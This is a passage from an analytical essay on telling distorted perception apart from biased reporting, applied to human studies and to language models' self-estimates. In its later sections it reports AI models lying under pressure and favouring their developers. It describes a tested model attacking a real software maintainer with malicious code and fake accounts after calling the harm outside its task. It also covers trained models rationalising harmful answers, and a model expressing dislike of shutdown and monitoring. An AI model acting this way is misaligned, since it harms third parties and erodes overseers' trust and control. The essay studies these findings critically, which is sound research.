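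An effect that survives the second-gap test must come at least partly from something other than perception, but its size matters for whether perception contributes too. In the equation R = T + I + S, the second gap cancels I, so any error that remains is S. The original version with the tape measures I + S. Subtracting the second-gap error from the tape error would therefore give an estimate of I, provided that S is the same in both versions. For example, if the rod reduced the reported width by 10 centimeters in both versions, none of the reduction would be perceptual. If it reduced the width by 10 centimeters with the tape but only 4 with the second gap, the other 6 could still be perceptual.

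The test does not count against the 1947 coin experiment, because the patch of light had no value as money, so an enlargement specific to coins would still have shown up in the children's matches. An experimenter could test for a canceling effect by having children adjust a disc to match the size of a poker chip, with each worth the same amount of candy. If value makes things look larger, both should look larger by the same amount, and the match should be accurate.

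### Why a change of criterion is ambiguous

Rewards can change people's answers without changing what they see, and we can calculate by how much using signal detection theory. Suppose an observer has to say whether a faint light came on, which it does on half of the trials. The sensory evidence varies from trial to trial because of noise. It averages 0 without the light and 1 with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

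A hit is a "yes" when the light came on, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it did not. *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception with opposing directions* gives the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1.

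| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Threshold at 0 | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |

The observer is equally good at telling light from no light in both rows, but says "yes" more often in the second. A reward alone can cause this, without changing what the observer sees. With the threshold at 0, evidence exactly at the threshold is about 1.65 times as likely without the light as with it. That threshold therefore earns the observer the most if a correct "yes" pays 1.65 times as much as a correct "no" and mistakes cost nothing.

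The second row could equally come from a change in perception. With the threshold still at 0.5, adding 0.5 to the evidence on every trial would give the same percentages, just as a change in apparent length did in the Müller-Lyer simulation. Witt and colleagues also found this ambiguity in published research on an illusion in which one flash of light looks like two when it comes with two beeps. They calculated that sensitivity was about the same with one beep (0.83) as with two (0.73), while the criterion changed greatly. If changes in the criterion came only from decisions, this would mean that people don't see the extra flash, but other experiments give good evidence that they do.

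Experimenters can learn more by changing which response goes with which stimulus. If someone just prefers the left key, their answers should lean toward whichever stimulus is assigned to that key, whereas a line that looks tilted should look tilted whichever key the person has to press. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (2019) reports an experiment of this kind on people's individual biases in a simple discrimination task. About half of the participants had biases that seemed purely sensory, and very few had purely decisional ones. But this method would not settle the orange juice case, since a student who prefers to answer "letter" because letters bring juice will do so with either key.

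### Reaction times and brain scans

Decision models use both people's answers and how long they take to give them. In the drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. If the starting point is closer to one boundary, the person needs less evidence for that answer, which researchers usually interpret as response bias. If the evidence drifts faster toward one boundary, they usually interpret this as a bias in perception. The two biases change the spread of reaction times in different ways, so researchers can estimate both from the same data.

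In an experiment published in 2019, Leong and three colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people as they looked at blends of a face and a scene. Participants earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger. Before each image, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on whether it would contain more face or more scene. The participant won 40 cents if the teammate was right or the opponent was wrong, and otherwise lost 40 cents.

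The actual mixture of the image decided the bet, so participants could not win it by giving a particular answer. They still tended to report the category that would have won them money. The opponent's bets help separate the effect of wanting an outcome from the effect of reading a word. If the word "face" in a bet had simply made participants think of faces, they should have reported more faces after an opponent's bet on "face", but they reported fewer. The bias also cost them money, since those with a stronger bias earned less. A second group of 28 people, tested outside the scanner, showed the same behavior.

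In this design, no answer could influence the bet, which removes an incentive present in the B/13 experiment. People may still favor a hopeful answer out of habit.

A model with both kinds of bias fitted the choices and reaction times best. On a measure where lower is better, it scored 12,535, against 12,546 for a bias in drift alone, 12,619 for a bias in the starting point alone and 12,735 for no bias. Most of the improvement therefore came from the drift. In the scans, brain activity characteristic of faces or scenes shifted toward the category people wanted to see, and this shift was associated with the bias in drift. The bias in the starting point was associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. The review *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* likewise concludes that motivation affects both perception and action, through distinct brain systems.

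This is better evidence for a change in processing than the answers alone would be. But drift measures how quickly evidence builds up for an answer, and a growing inclination to give that answer can also increase it. Researchers have found changes in drift even when rewards affect movements rather than perceptual judgments. The brain activity also has more than one possible explanation, since people who hope to see a face may look at the eyes in the blended image, which would increase face-related activity by changing what reaches the brain.

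### Following a moving dot

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, looked for a way to measure people's internal estimate separately from their answers. When people follow a moving object with their eyes, their eye speed usually matches the speed they perceive. Twenty people watched two dots move one after the other and said which was faster. In the first block, without extra rewards, their eye movements and answers agreed closely (a correlation of 0.95). In the second block, a correct answer paid 10 cents if the first dot was faster and 1 cent if the second was, or the reverse.

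The answers shifted toward the better-paid dot by an average of 1.75, on a scale based on the speed at which the two dots seemed equal. The eye movements barely shifted, by 0.04. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the reward changed what people said and not what they saw. In the equation's terms, they measured R and used eye movements as a stand-in for the internal estimate, so they could see that the change was mostly in S.

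The result is less decisive than the two averages suggest, because individuals varied. A 95 percent confidence interval for the shift in eye movements runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, which includes a perceptual shift half as large as the shift in the answers. The payments also gave people a reason to bias their answers. Wolf and colleagues note that people earned the most by answering correctly, but someone who couldn't tell which dot was faster did better to name the one that paid ten times as much. The experiment shows that rewards can change reports without changing perception much, but not that this happened in the 2019 experiment, where a biased answer earned nothing extra.

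Wolf and colleagues' other experiments concern where people look. In one, 60 people searched for digits hidden in visual noise at two places, one of which usually offered larger rewards. They were slightly better at detecting digits at the valuable place, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Their gaze also landed closer to that place, and after the researchers accounted for this, no difference in sensitivity remained.

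They then tested ambiguous figures, including the B/13 and the horse-seal drawing. People's gaze had usually moved before their perception switched from one reading to the other. In another experiment, 24 people had to keep their eyes on one of two spots. The choice of spot affected whether they saw a B or a 13, but its effect on the horse-seal drawing was not statistically significant. Balcetis and Dunning used the horse-seal drawing when they swapped the rewards, so gaze is a weaker explanation for their most careful experiment than for their first.

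Another difficulty is that the figures differed in size. Wolf's B/13 figure was nearly 12 degrees wide, and people looked at places about 2.4 degrees apart depending on which reading they tried to see. Balcetis and Dunning's figure was one inch wide, or about 3 degrees from 20 inches away, so most of it would have been close to the center of gaze wherever the students looked. Wolf and colleagues also offered no rewards in their experiments with ambiguous figures. They showed that rewards can move people's gaze and that gaze can change what people see, but they did not show both steps with the same picture.

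If both steps do occur, they count against the theory that desire changes visual processing, but they are compatible with the idea that people's wishes affect what they see. A student who looks at one part of a figure in the hope of juice, and therefore sees a B, accurately reports what they see. The wish has changed the internal estimate by changing the input. Firestone and Scholl would not count this as an effect of cognition on perception, since they want to know whether vision works independently of the rest of the mind. But the wish has still influenced the report, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust it, and encouraging the student to be more honest would not remove that influence.

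## Comparing models' self-estimates with their behaviour

Wolf and colleagues compared people's eye movements with their answers. Investigators can similarly compare a language model's statements about itself with its behavior. When the model estimates its own ability, its performance gives the true value, T. In other cases, the behavior is only a second output, and investigators have to show that both outputs should depend on the same internal estimate.

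### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it succeeds as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, it should solve about 80 percent of the tasks it gives itself an 80 percent chance of solving. A single task is weak evidence of calibration, because a model that fails may still have had an 80 percent chance of succeeding. A better test is to have the model estimate its chances on 100 coding tasks and then attempt them all.

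| Stated chance | Tasks | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 70% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The average stated chance is 80 percent and the model solves 60 percent of the tasks, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Its estimates still carry some information, since it does better on the tasks it rates higher. Researchers measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half:

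AUROC = (35/60 × 25/40) + ½ × (35/60 × 15/40 + 25/60 × 25/40) ≈ 0.60

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. Lowering every estimate by 20 points would make the model perfectly calibrated but leave its AUROC at 0.60. If it gave every task a 60 percent chance, it would also be calibrated, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

Overconfidence is the average of I + S over many tasks. An AUROC above 0.5 means the reports depend on something related to how hard each task is for the model, so they can't come only from a habit of sounding confident. But it doesn't show how the extra 20 points divide between I and S.

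### Predicting success on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, as measured by AUROC. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at making this distinction, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The newest models tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

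Barkan and colleagues warned the models that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", but the models still overestimated their chances. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. Models that can reason first might give different estimates.

In a second experiment, each model was offered nine tasks in a row. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one, and it could decline any offer. Half of the tasks were within its ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. All the models' average estimates of their chance of success stayed above 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and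 its profit stayed near zero.

Barkan and colleagues attribute cautious decisions like Sonnet's to risk aversion. If p is the chance of success, an offer is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model that cares only about average profit should accept whenever p is above 50 percent. The models behaved as if their threshold were higher. However, response bias would produce the same pattern. If a model accepts whenever its internal estimate is above 50 percent, but adds 20 percentage points to that estimate when it answers, it will accept only offers with a stated chance above 70 percent. It will then look risk-averse even though it cares only about average profit.

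Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the stated numbers may differ from a "true confidence" that guides decisions. They are reassured by how well the numbers predict the decisions, but the numbers would predict them just as well if the models exaggerated them all by the same amount. The models also had to write the probability and then the decision in the same reply. Since a language model takes its own earlier words as input, the decision could follow from the stated number. Asking for the two in separate conversations would be a better test.

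The prompt also told the models that any earlier failure on an accepted offer showed they had been overconfident, and that they should be more judicious. A model that then declined more offers may have been following this advice rather than revising an estimate of its ability.

The models' continued overconfidence after repeated failures is also less surprising given how few results they had seen. Suppose a model starts with the confidence it would have after solving eight of ten similar tasks. By the ninth offer it has seen at most eight more results, say four successes and four failures. A sensible estimate is then 12 out of 18, or 67 percent, still well above the true rate of 50 percent. A model that declined some offers learned even less, because it saw results only for those it accepted.

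A third experiment used 499 longer tasks in which models repaired software, taking up to 70 actions per task. After every action, the model estimated its chance of succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the work went on, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, then slowly gained it on tasks they would fail. A person who badly wanted to succeed might show the same pattern, but so would a model that treated every completed step as progress.

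### Possible causes of overconfidence

Overconfidence has at least three possible causes that don't involve a model wanting to succeed. People mostly publish code that works, so a model trained on published code may predict that most tasks will succeed. The model may also have poor information about its own abilities, because its training text was largely written before it existed and describes other programmers and earlier models. Raters may also have rewarded confident answers. The first two causes would put the error in I, and the third could put it in either I or S.

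A comparison like the one between coins and cardboard discs would narrow this down. Investigators could ask a model to estimate another model's chances on the same tasks as well as its own, and calculate

(own estimate − own success rate) − (estimate for the other − the other's success rate).

A result near zero would suggest that the model is optimistic about coding tasks in general, while a positive result would suggest something specific to its estimates of itself. Barkan and colleagues did not make this comparison. Even a positive result would not show motive, because training may reward a model for sounding sure of its own work in particular. Testing for motive requires changing what the model stands to gain, but their experiment used the same $1 stakes for every offer.

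### Personality questionnaires

Questionnaires ask a model about its general tendencies rather than its chance of solving a task. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models two standard questionnaires, one on five broad personality traits and one on self-regulation. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, for example, they chose how many cards to turn over, weighing possible gains against losses. A test of sycophancy checked whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma when they saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

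In people, some of these traits predict behaviour. Agreeable people tend to conform more, for instance, and people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those ran in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50. Counting all links, significant or not, only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance, matching the human direction 82 percent of the time.

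This result is weaker evidence of a gap between self-estimates and behaviour than it appears. The human findings concern differences between people, but Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, using repeated runs with different prompts and randomness settings. They therefore tested whether a model was more sycophantic in runs where it described itself as slightly more agreeable. Few psychologists would expect small changes in one person's questionnaire answers to predict that person's behaviour so closely. Post-training also made most of the models' trait scores steadier, which left less variation that could correlate with behaviour on any task.

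Human correlations are also a problematic standard because a model could describe its own agreeableness correctly and still not be sycophantic, if the two tendencies aren't connected in models as they are in people. A direct test would ask the model how often it will switch its answer when a user disagrees, and then count the switches. The count would provide a measured T to compare with the model's self-estimate.

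Han and colleagues' other experiment avoids the problem of small variations. They told the models to adopt an agreeable personality, then tested how well questionnaire answers and sycophancy scores predicted which runs had received this instruction. With one version of the instruction, each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had received it by about 50, while each extra standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. Across three versions, the largest multiplier for sycophancy was about 1.4. An instruction to be self-regulated likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no clear effect on risk-taking in the card game.

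An instruction to be agreeable is almost an instruction to tick the agreeable answers, so this is close to a pure demonstration of demand characteristics. It shows how easily a questionnaire score can change while the behavior it is supposed to predict doesn't. It doesn't show that the original answers were wrong, since the instruction might have replaced an accurate self-description with an inaccurate one.

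### An attack that a model called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

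In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the attack, the model called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to find out whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from summaries of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. From the same edited summary, they either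 let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. The model was therefore not simply ignoring the summary while it worked, because an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks, although information about the harm had stopped none.

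Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But the size of the gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

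Asking a model directly about harm may make it consider harm when it otherwise wouldn't. Depending on the model, 43 to 89 percent of the attacks involved no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In those runs, the model may not have estimated the harm until someone asked. The equation assumes that each report reflects a single internal estimate, but the question and the task may have led to different computations. If so, the gap shows that the model was inconsistent across two situations, not necessarily that it privately held one view while acting on another.

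Järviniemi and colleagues propose that Mythos 5 used a form of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file.

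Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The model became more likely to reach this conclusion as the task went on, although the evidence for it had not improved.

The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence of a preference than it looks. The maintainer really was a person, so the researchers would seldom have judged an argument for that conclusion clearly invalid. Repeating the test with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model then made equally poor arguments that the maintainer was real. A model that had learned to expect simulated targets in security exercises would also err in one direction, even if it had no preference about the answer. And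 because the model works from its own summaries, it could repeat an early mistake until the mistake became entrenched.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored completing tasks, but they call their evidence indirect because they lack details of the training. If they are right, Mythos 5 may have something that works like a preference for finishing its task. To call its error a motivated distortion, researchers would still have to show that this preference caused the mistaken belief, for example by varying how much the belief helps the model finish and checking whether the error changes.

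Models' behaviour in such tests can also respond to cues. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The later models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. Orne's volunteers changed what they did, not only what they said, when they added up digits for hours because an experimenter had asked them to. A model's actions are likewise not a neutral standard for judging what it says about itself.

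### Stated probabilities of consciousness

Nobody can measure T for some self-estimates, such as a model's estimate of how likely it is to be conscious. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model and its pre-release tests. Anthropic first included a model welfare assessment in its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Isn't Sure About Claude AI Consciousness*, the later card for Claude Opus 4.6 records that the model, under a variety of prompts, gave itself a 15 to 20 percent probability of being conscious.

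MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 Claims 41% Odds It's a 'Moral Patient'* reports a figure of 41 percent from the Claude Opus 5 system card. The question was different from the earlier one, so this does not mean the estimate has doubled. A moral patient is a being whose experiences or interests deserve moral consideration in their own right. Someone who thinks a being could have such interests without being conscious should give moral patienthood a higher probability than consciousness.

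Nobody can check whether these numbers are calibrated, because that would require comparing the answers with the facts for a set of systems already known to be conscious or not. Anthropic writes that there is no scientific consensus on whether current or future AI systems could be conscious, or even on how to approach the question. Similar answers to many prompts show that the report is stable, but not that it is accurate.

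The answers may also be a direct result of training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants its models to have. Anthropic writes that the document plays a crucial role in training and "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but that training is difficult and the model may not always live up to the document. The company also says it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because Claude is trained on human text. A model could therefore have learned to talk about its own mind from what people have written about theirs.

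*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) also quotes passages from the constitution in which Anthropic writes that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, and that questions about Claude's consciousness "remain deeply uncertain". A model that had learned this position would probably avoid numbers close to 0 or 100 percent, so answers of 15, 20 or 41 percent would be expected whether or not the model has any information about its own consciousness. Developers could find out how much the wording contributed to a particular answer only by comparing models trained with and without it.

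Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, objects that Anthropic is in effect teaching Claude that it may be conscious. He maintains that AI systems are not conscious. The training weakens the model's answer as evidence of consciousness, but it is not evidence against consciousness. If a developer trained a model to deny being conscious, a stated probability of zero would be no more informative than one of 20 percent.

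## Experiments that change a model's incentives or training

When a model's statements about itself don't match its behavior, experimenters need more evidence than the mismatch itself to find the cause. They can change the consequences of the model's answers, or change its training, and check whether the answers change.

In an invented example, two batteries both last 100 hours, and the model's developer makes one of them. An experimenter first asks the model neutrally how long each battery lasts, then adds some pressure to please by asking as a user who has just bought the battery and hopes it was a good choice.

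| | Ordinary battery | Favored battery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| Pressure to please | 100 | 115 | 15 |

An experimenter who used only the pressured questions would find a 15-hour effect. Subtracting the neutral difference gives

(115 − 100) − (102 − 100) = 13,

so 13 of the 15 hours depend on the reporting conditions. They belong to S if the user's remark changed how the model answered and left its internal estimate alone. That is an assumption, because anything in a prompt can also serve as evidence. A user who said the battery had lasted for ages would have given the model a reason to raise its estimate. A user who only hopes for a good battery has not.

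The remaining 2 hours may not come from motivation. The model may have read more praise of its developer's batteries than of other batteries, which would raise its internal estimate without any preference. Or raters may have rewarded flattering answers about the developer during post-training, in which case the 2 hours are response bias. That bias would still appear under neutral questioning, because a neutral prompt removes only the cues in the prompt, not the effects of training. The neutral answer is therefore also a report, and it may contain an S of its own.

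The El Greco test, which compares the thing being judged with something that should be distorted in the same way, can help explain those extra 2 hours. Suppose the developer makes a range of batteries, and the model sees a technical description of each but not its battery life. The experimenter asks which of the others lasts as long as the first. If favoring the developer raises every internal estimate by 2 percent, the errors cancel and the model should pick another 100-hour battery. If it picks one that lasts 102 hours, at least part of the error must come from something else, such as a habit of overstating the life of whichever battery the question is about. A correct match would be less informative, because a habit of overstating the life of all the developer's batteries equally would cancel too. None of the studies below used this test.

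### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared what 30 models said under pressure with what they said when asked neutrally. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. People wrote prompts that gave the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for text for a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers also asked about the same fact neutrally three times, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. They treated consistent neutral answers as the model's belief and counted a statement that contradicted that belief as a lie.

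By this measure, Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. All three are old models by now. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts but did not lie less. Some very small models had among the lowest rates, such as Llama 3.2 1B at 13 percent, partly because a model with no consistent belief can't count as lying.

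In the battery example, this is the comparison between 102 and 115. It shows that the reporting conditions matter, and for a well-known fact, the pressure is unlikely to have changed the model's internal estimate. Ren and colleagues also avoided prompts that claimed to offer new evidence. But they treat a model's "belief" as the answer it gives consistently to neutral prompts, so a habit that affects neutral and pressured answers alike would count as part of the belief.

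The design also has no equivalent of the ordinary battery. The pressured prompts differ from the neutral ones in length, role and task as well as in the incentive to misstate the fact. A model might contradict itself more often whenever it drafts a press statement, even if nobody gains from the error. An experimenter could test this by asking for equally elaborate press statements in which the true figure is the convenient one.

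Ren and colleagues checked their labels by taking GPT-4o out of its role afterward and asking whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the labels 84 percent of the time. This makes it less likely that the model simply misunderstood the prompts, although these answers are also self-reports and could be false.

### Estimates that decide a donation

The study most similar to the coin experiment is *Value Leakage*, in which Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In some prompts, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In others, the two causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so if a model ignored the bet, half of its estimates should fall on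 the side that funds the good cause.

About 90 percent of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side, compared with 58 percent for GPT-5.6. The first three models scored about 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every answer lands on the good side. Swapping the causes makes this a much better design than comparing coins with discs, because the desirable direction reverses while the question and the threshold stay the same. A tendency to give high numbers, or numbers near the threshold, therefore averages out.

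The cause of the bias is less clear. A user who calls one outcome good has practically told the model which answer would be welcome, so the models might have been pleasing the user. Betley and colleagues tested this with a bet that decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favored the user, though less than they had favored the good cause. The bias was at or near its highest when the bet involved no charity and the user and friend would have to run 200 meters naked if the estimate fell on the wrong side. Concern for the user may therefore explain much of the effect.

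The models' written reasoning shows that similar biases can arise in different ways. Qwen3.6 wrote that it should aim above the threshold to support the good cause, and then did. This is explicit response bias. Claude Opus 4.6, which needed a number below 40 million, lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while writing that it was ignoring the bet.

Whether the second error belongs to I or S again depends on whether we take the internal estimate to be the first figure of 54 million or the figure the model has reached when it answers. This error can arise without any single step being false. Suppose each fresh calculation has an even chance of landing on the good side, and the model stops as soon as one does. It will end on the good side 87.5 percent of the time with up to three attempts, and about 94 percent with up to four. Betley and colleagues found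 that models tend to reason for longer when their first estimate is on the bad side.

In a more realistic test, users asked for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years and mentioned that they were thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models didn't favor OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google. The user hopes for the same answer whichever company the prompt names, so sycophancy can't easily explain the difference. Some models reinterpreted the question as one about the named company's prospects, but that can't explain the results of a second test, which asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favored Anthropic in that test.

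The best-controlled experiment involved grading. One model wrote four answers to each question, and the researchers randomly labeled them as the work of four different models, so true quality differed between labels only by chance. When choosing the best answers to mathematical proof questions, Claude Code picked those labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and those labeled GPT-4o in 26 percent. OpenAI's agent, Codex, treated the two labels equally on these questions but favored the GPT-4o label on everyday requests.

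Betley and colleagues mostly inferred a model's values from the biases that those values are supposed to explain. This is a little circular, and it makes the null results ambiguous, because GPT models may report more neutrally or may not favor OpenAI. One experiment avoids the problem by measuring preferences first. Models rated 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, were asked to pick one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had rated highly (a correlation of 0.82). Giving it a clock as a source of randomness reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because it often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it. With a coin flip, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14. The ratings might still reflect what the model considers good for the user rather than what it prefers, since its scores for the two were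 closely related.

### Forecasts of success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for wishful forecasts without needing to know the true probabilities. They gave 16 models 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. Their measure of optimism is

skew = success − (100 − failure).

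Fourteen models had positive averages, from 4 to 17 points, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative averages.

But the formula is the same as success + failure − 100, which treats the two outcomes alike. Suppose a student has a 60 percent chance of passing. A wishful but consistent model might give 80 percent for passing and 20 for failing, and its skew would be zero. A model that gives 60 percent for passing and 55 for failing has a skew of 15 and counts as optimistic, although its only error is to exaggerate the chance of failure. A positive skew shows that a model's two probabilities add up to more than 100 percent, which could come from a habit of raising the probability of whatever the question mentions.

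The study is more useful as evidence about habits that models learn in training. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after post-training, using the same neutral questions. Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. The two largest Llama models gave usable answers only about 60 percent of the time before post-training, so their figures are less certain. Both versions of each model had the same first stage of training, so post-training must have caused the change. The skew appeared only when the models had to come up with a probability themselves; when a scenario stated one, they repeated it.

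### Motives supplied by the prompt

Researchers can also give a model an identity that might bias it. Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with assigned personas, defined by traits such as gender or political affiliation, showed humanlike motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Pate, He and colleagues tested whether models do this without a persona by repeating four political studies with ten models. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law.

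The models did not reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues ranked the conditions of each study by people's average opinions and again by the models'. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Many results are missing because the models often declined to give an opinion, and only three of the ten models answered often enough in all four studies.

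This result is weak evidence that models are free of motivated reasoning. Asking someone to justify their party affiliation can strengthen a loyalty they already have, but a model without a party has no such loyalty. Assigning the model a persona gives it an identity but also indicates what sort of answer to give, so a model that plays a conservative may just be predicting what conservatives would say. The experiment in which hypnotized adults believed they were poor had the same weakness.

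An experimenter could check this by asking the same model, without a persona, to predict how a person of that description would answer. If the predictions match the answers the model gave with the persona, its knowledge of people is enough to explain those answers. Pate and colleagues added demographic descriptions in one of their four studies, and the models still failed to reproduce the human results, so personas don't reliably produce the effect.

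### Preferences created by training

Training can give a model a new tendency, much as exchanging poker chips for candy gave the chips a value. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, did this with reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. They trained five copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. One scored highly for recommending safe options over gambles, and another for recommending the gambles. A third learned to prefer immediate rewards, a fourth learned to prefer delayed ones, and the fifth learned to comply with harmful requests.

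Howe and Carroll then gave each copy written principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned. Over ten rounds of training, the copies followed the principles less and less, and their reasoning increasingly twisted them to fit the trained answer. In one case, the reasoning was that writing a racist essay would be good for society because angry readers would raise awareness and so help end racism. A larger model scored how strained the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples, and their scores matched on 27 and were within a point of each other on 46. Such reasoning can also mislead a smaller model that checks the answers.

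The copies started out identical and learned opposite preferences, so training, rather than the gambles themselves, caused one to defend risk and the other caution. It is less certain that the reasoning was motivated, which Howe and Carroll define as working toward a desired outcome. In their main experiment, they prompted the model to give its view of the correct response and then go through the principles. A model with a strong habit of giving one answer would then have to write something that led from the principles to that answer, whether or not it had anything like a desire. When the prompt told the models to follow the principles directly, strained reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

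Anyone can calculate each gamble's expected value, so an experimenter could ask the trained copies for it and check their answers. If the copy trained to take risks overstates the value, the training has changed its estimate as well as its recommendation. If it gives the right value but still recommends a bad gamble, the training has changed only its recommendation.

### Training a model to make claims about itself

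*Consciousness Cluster* (Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes giving GPT-4.1 additional training on text in which it claims to be conscious. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the model then expressed sadness about being shut down, dislike of having its reasoning monitored, and a desire for more autonomy and lasting memory. None of these preferences appeared in the training text. Chua warns that including an answer such as "I feel angry when I am shut down" would have spoiled the experiment by telling the model what to prefer. The researchers also trained a control model on short answers in the same format that did not claim consciousness, which makes it less likely that the format caused the shift.

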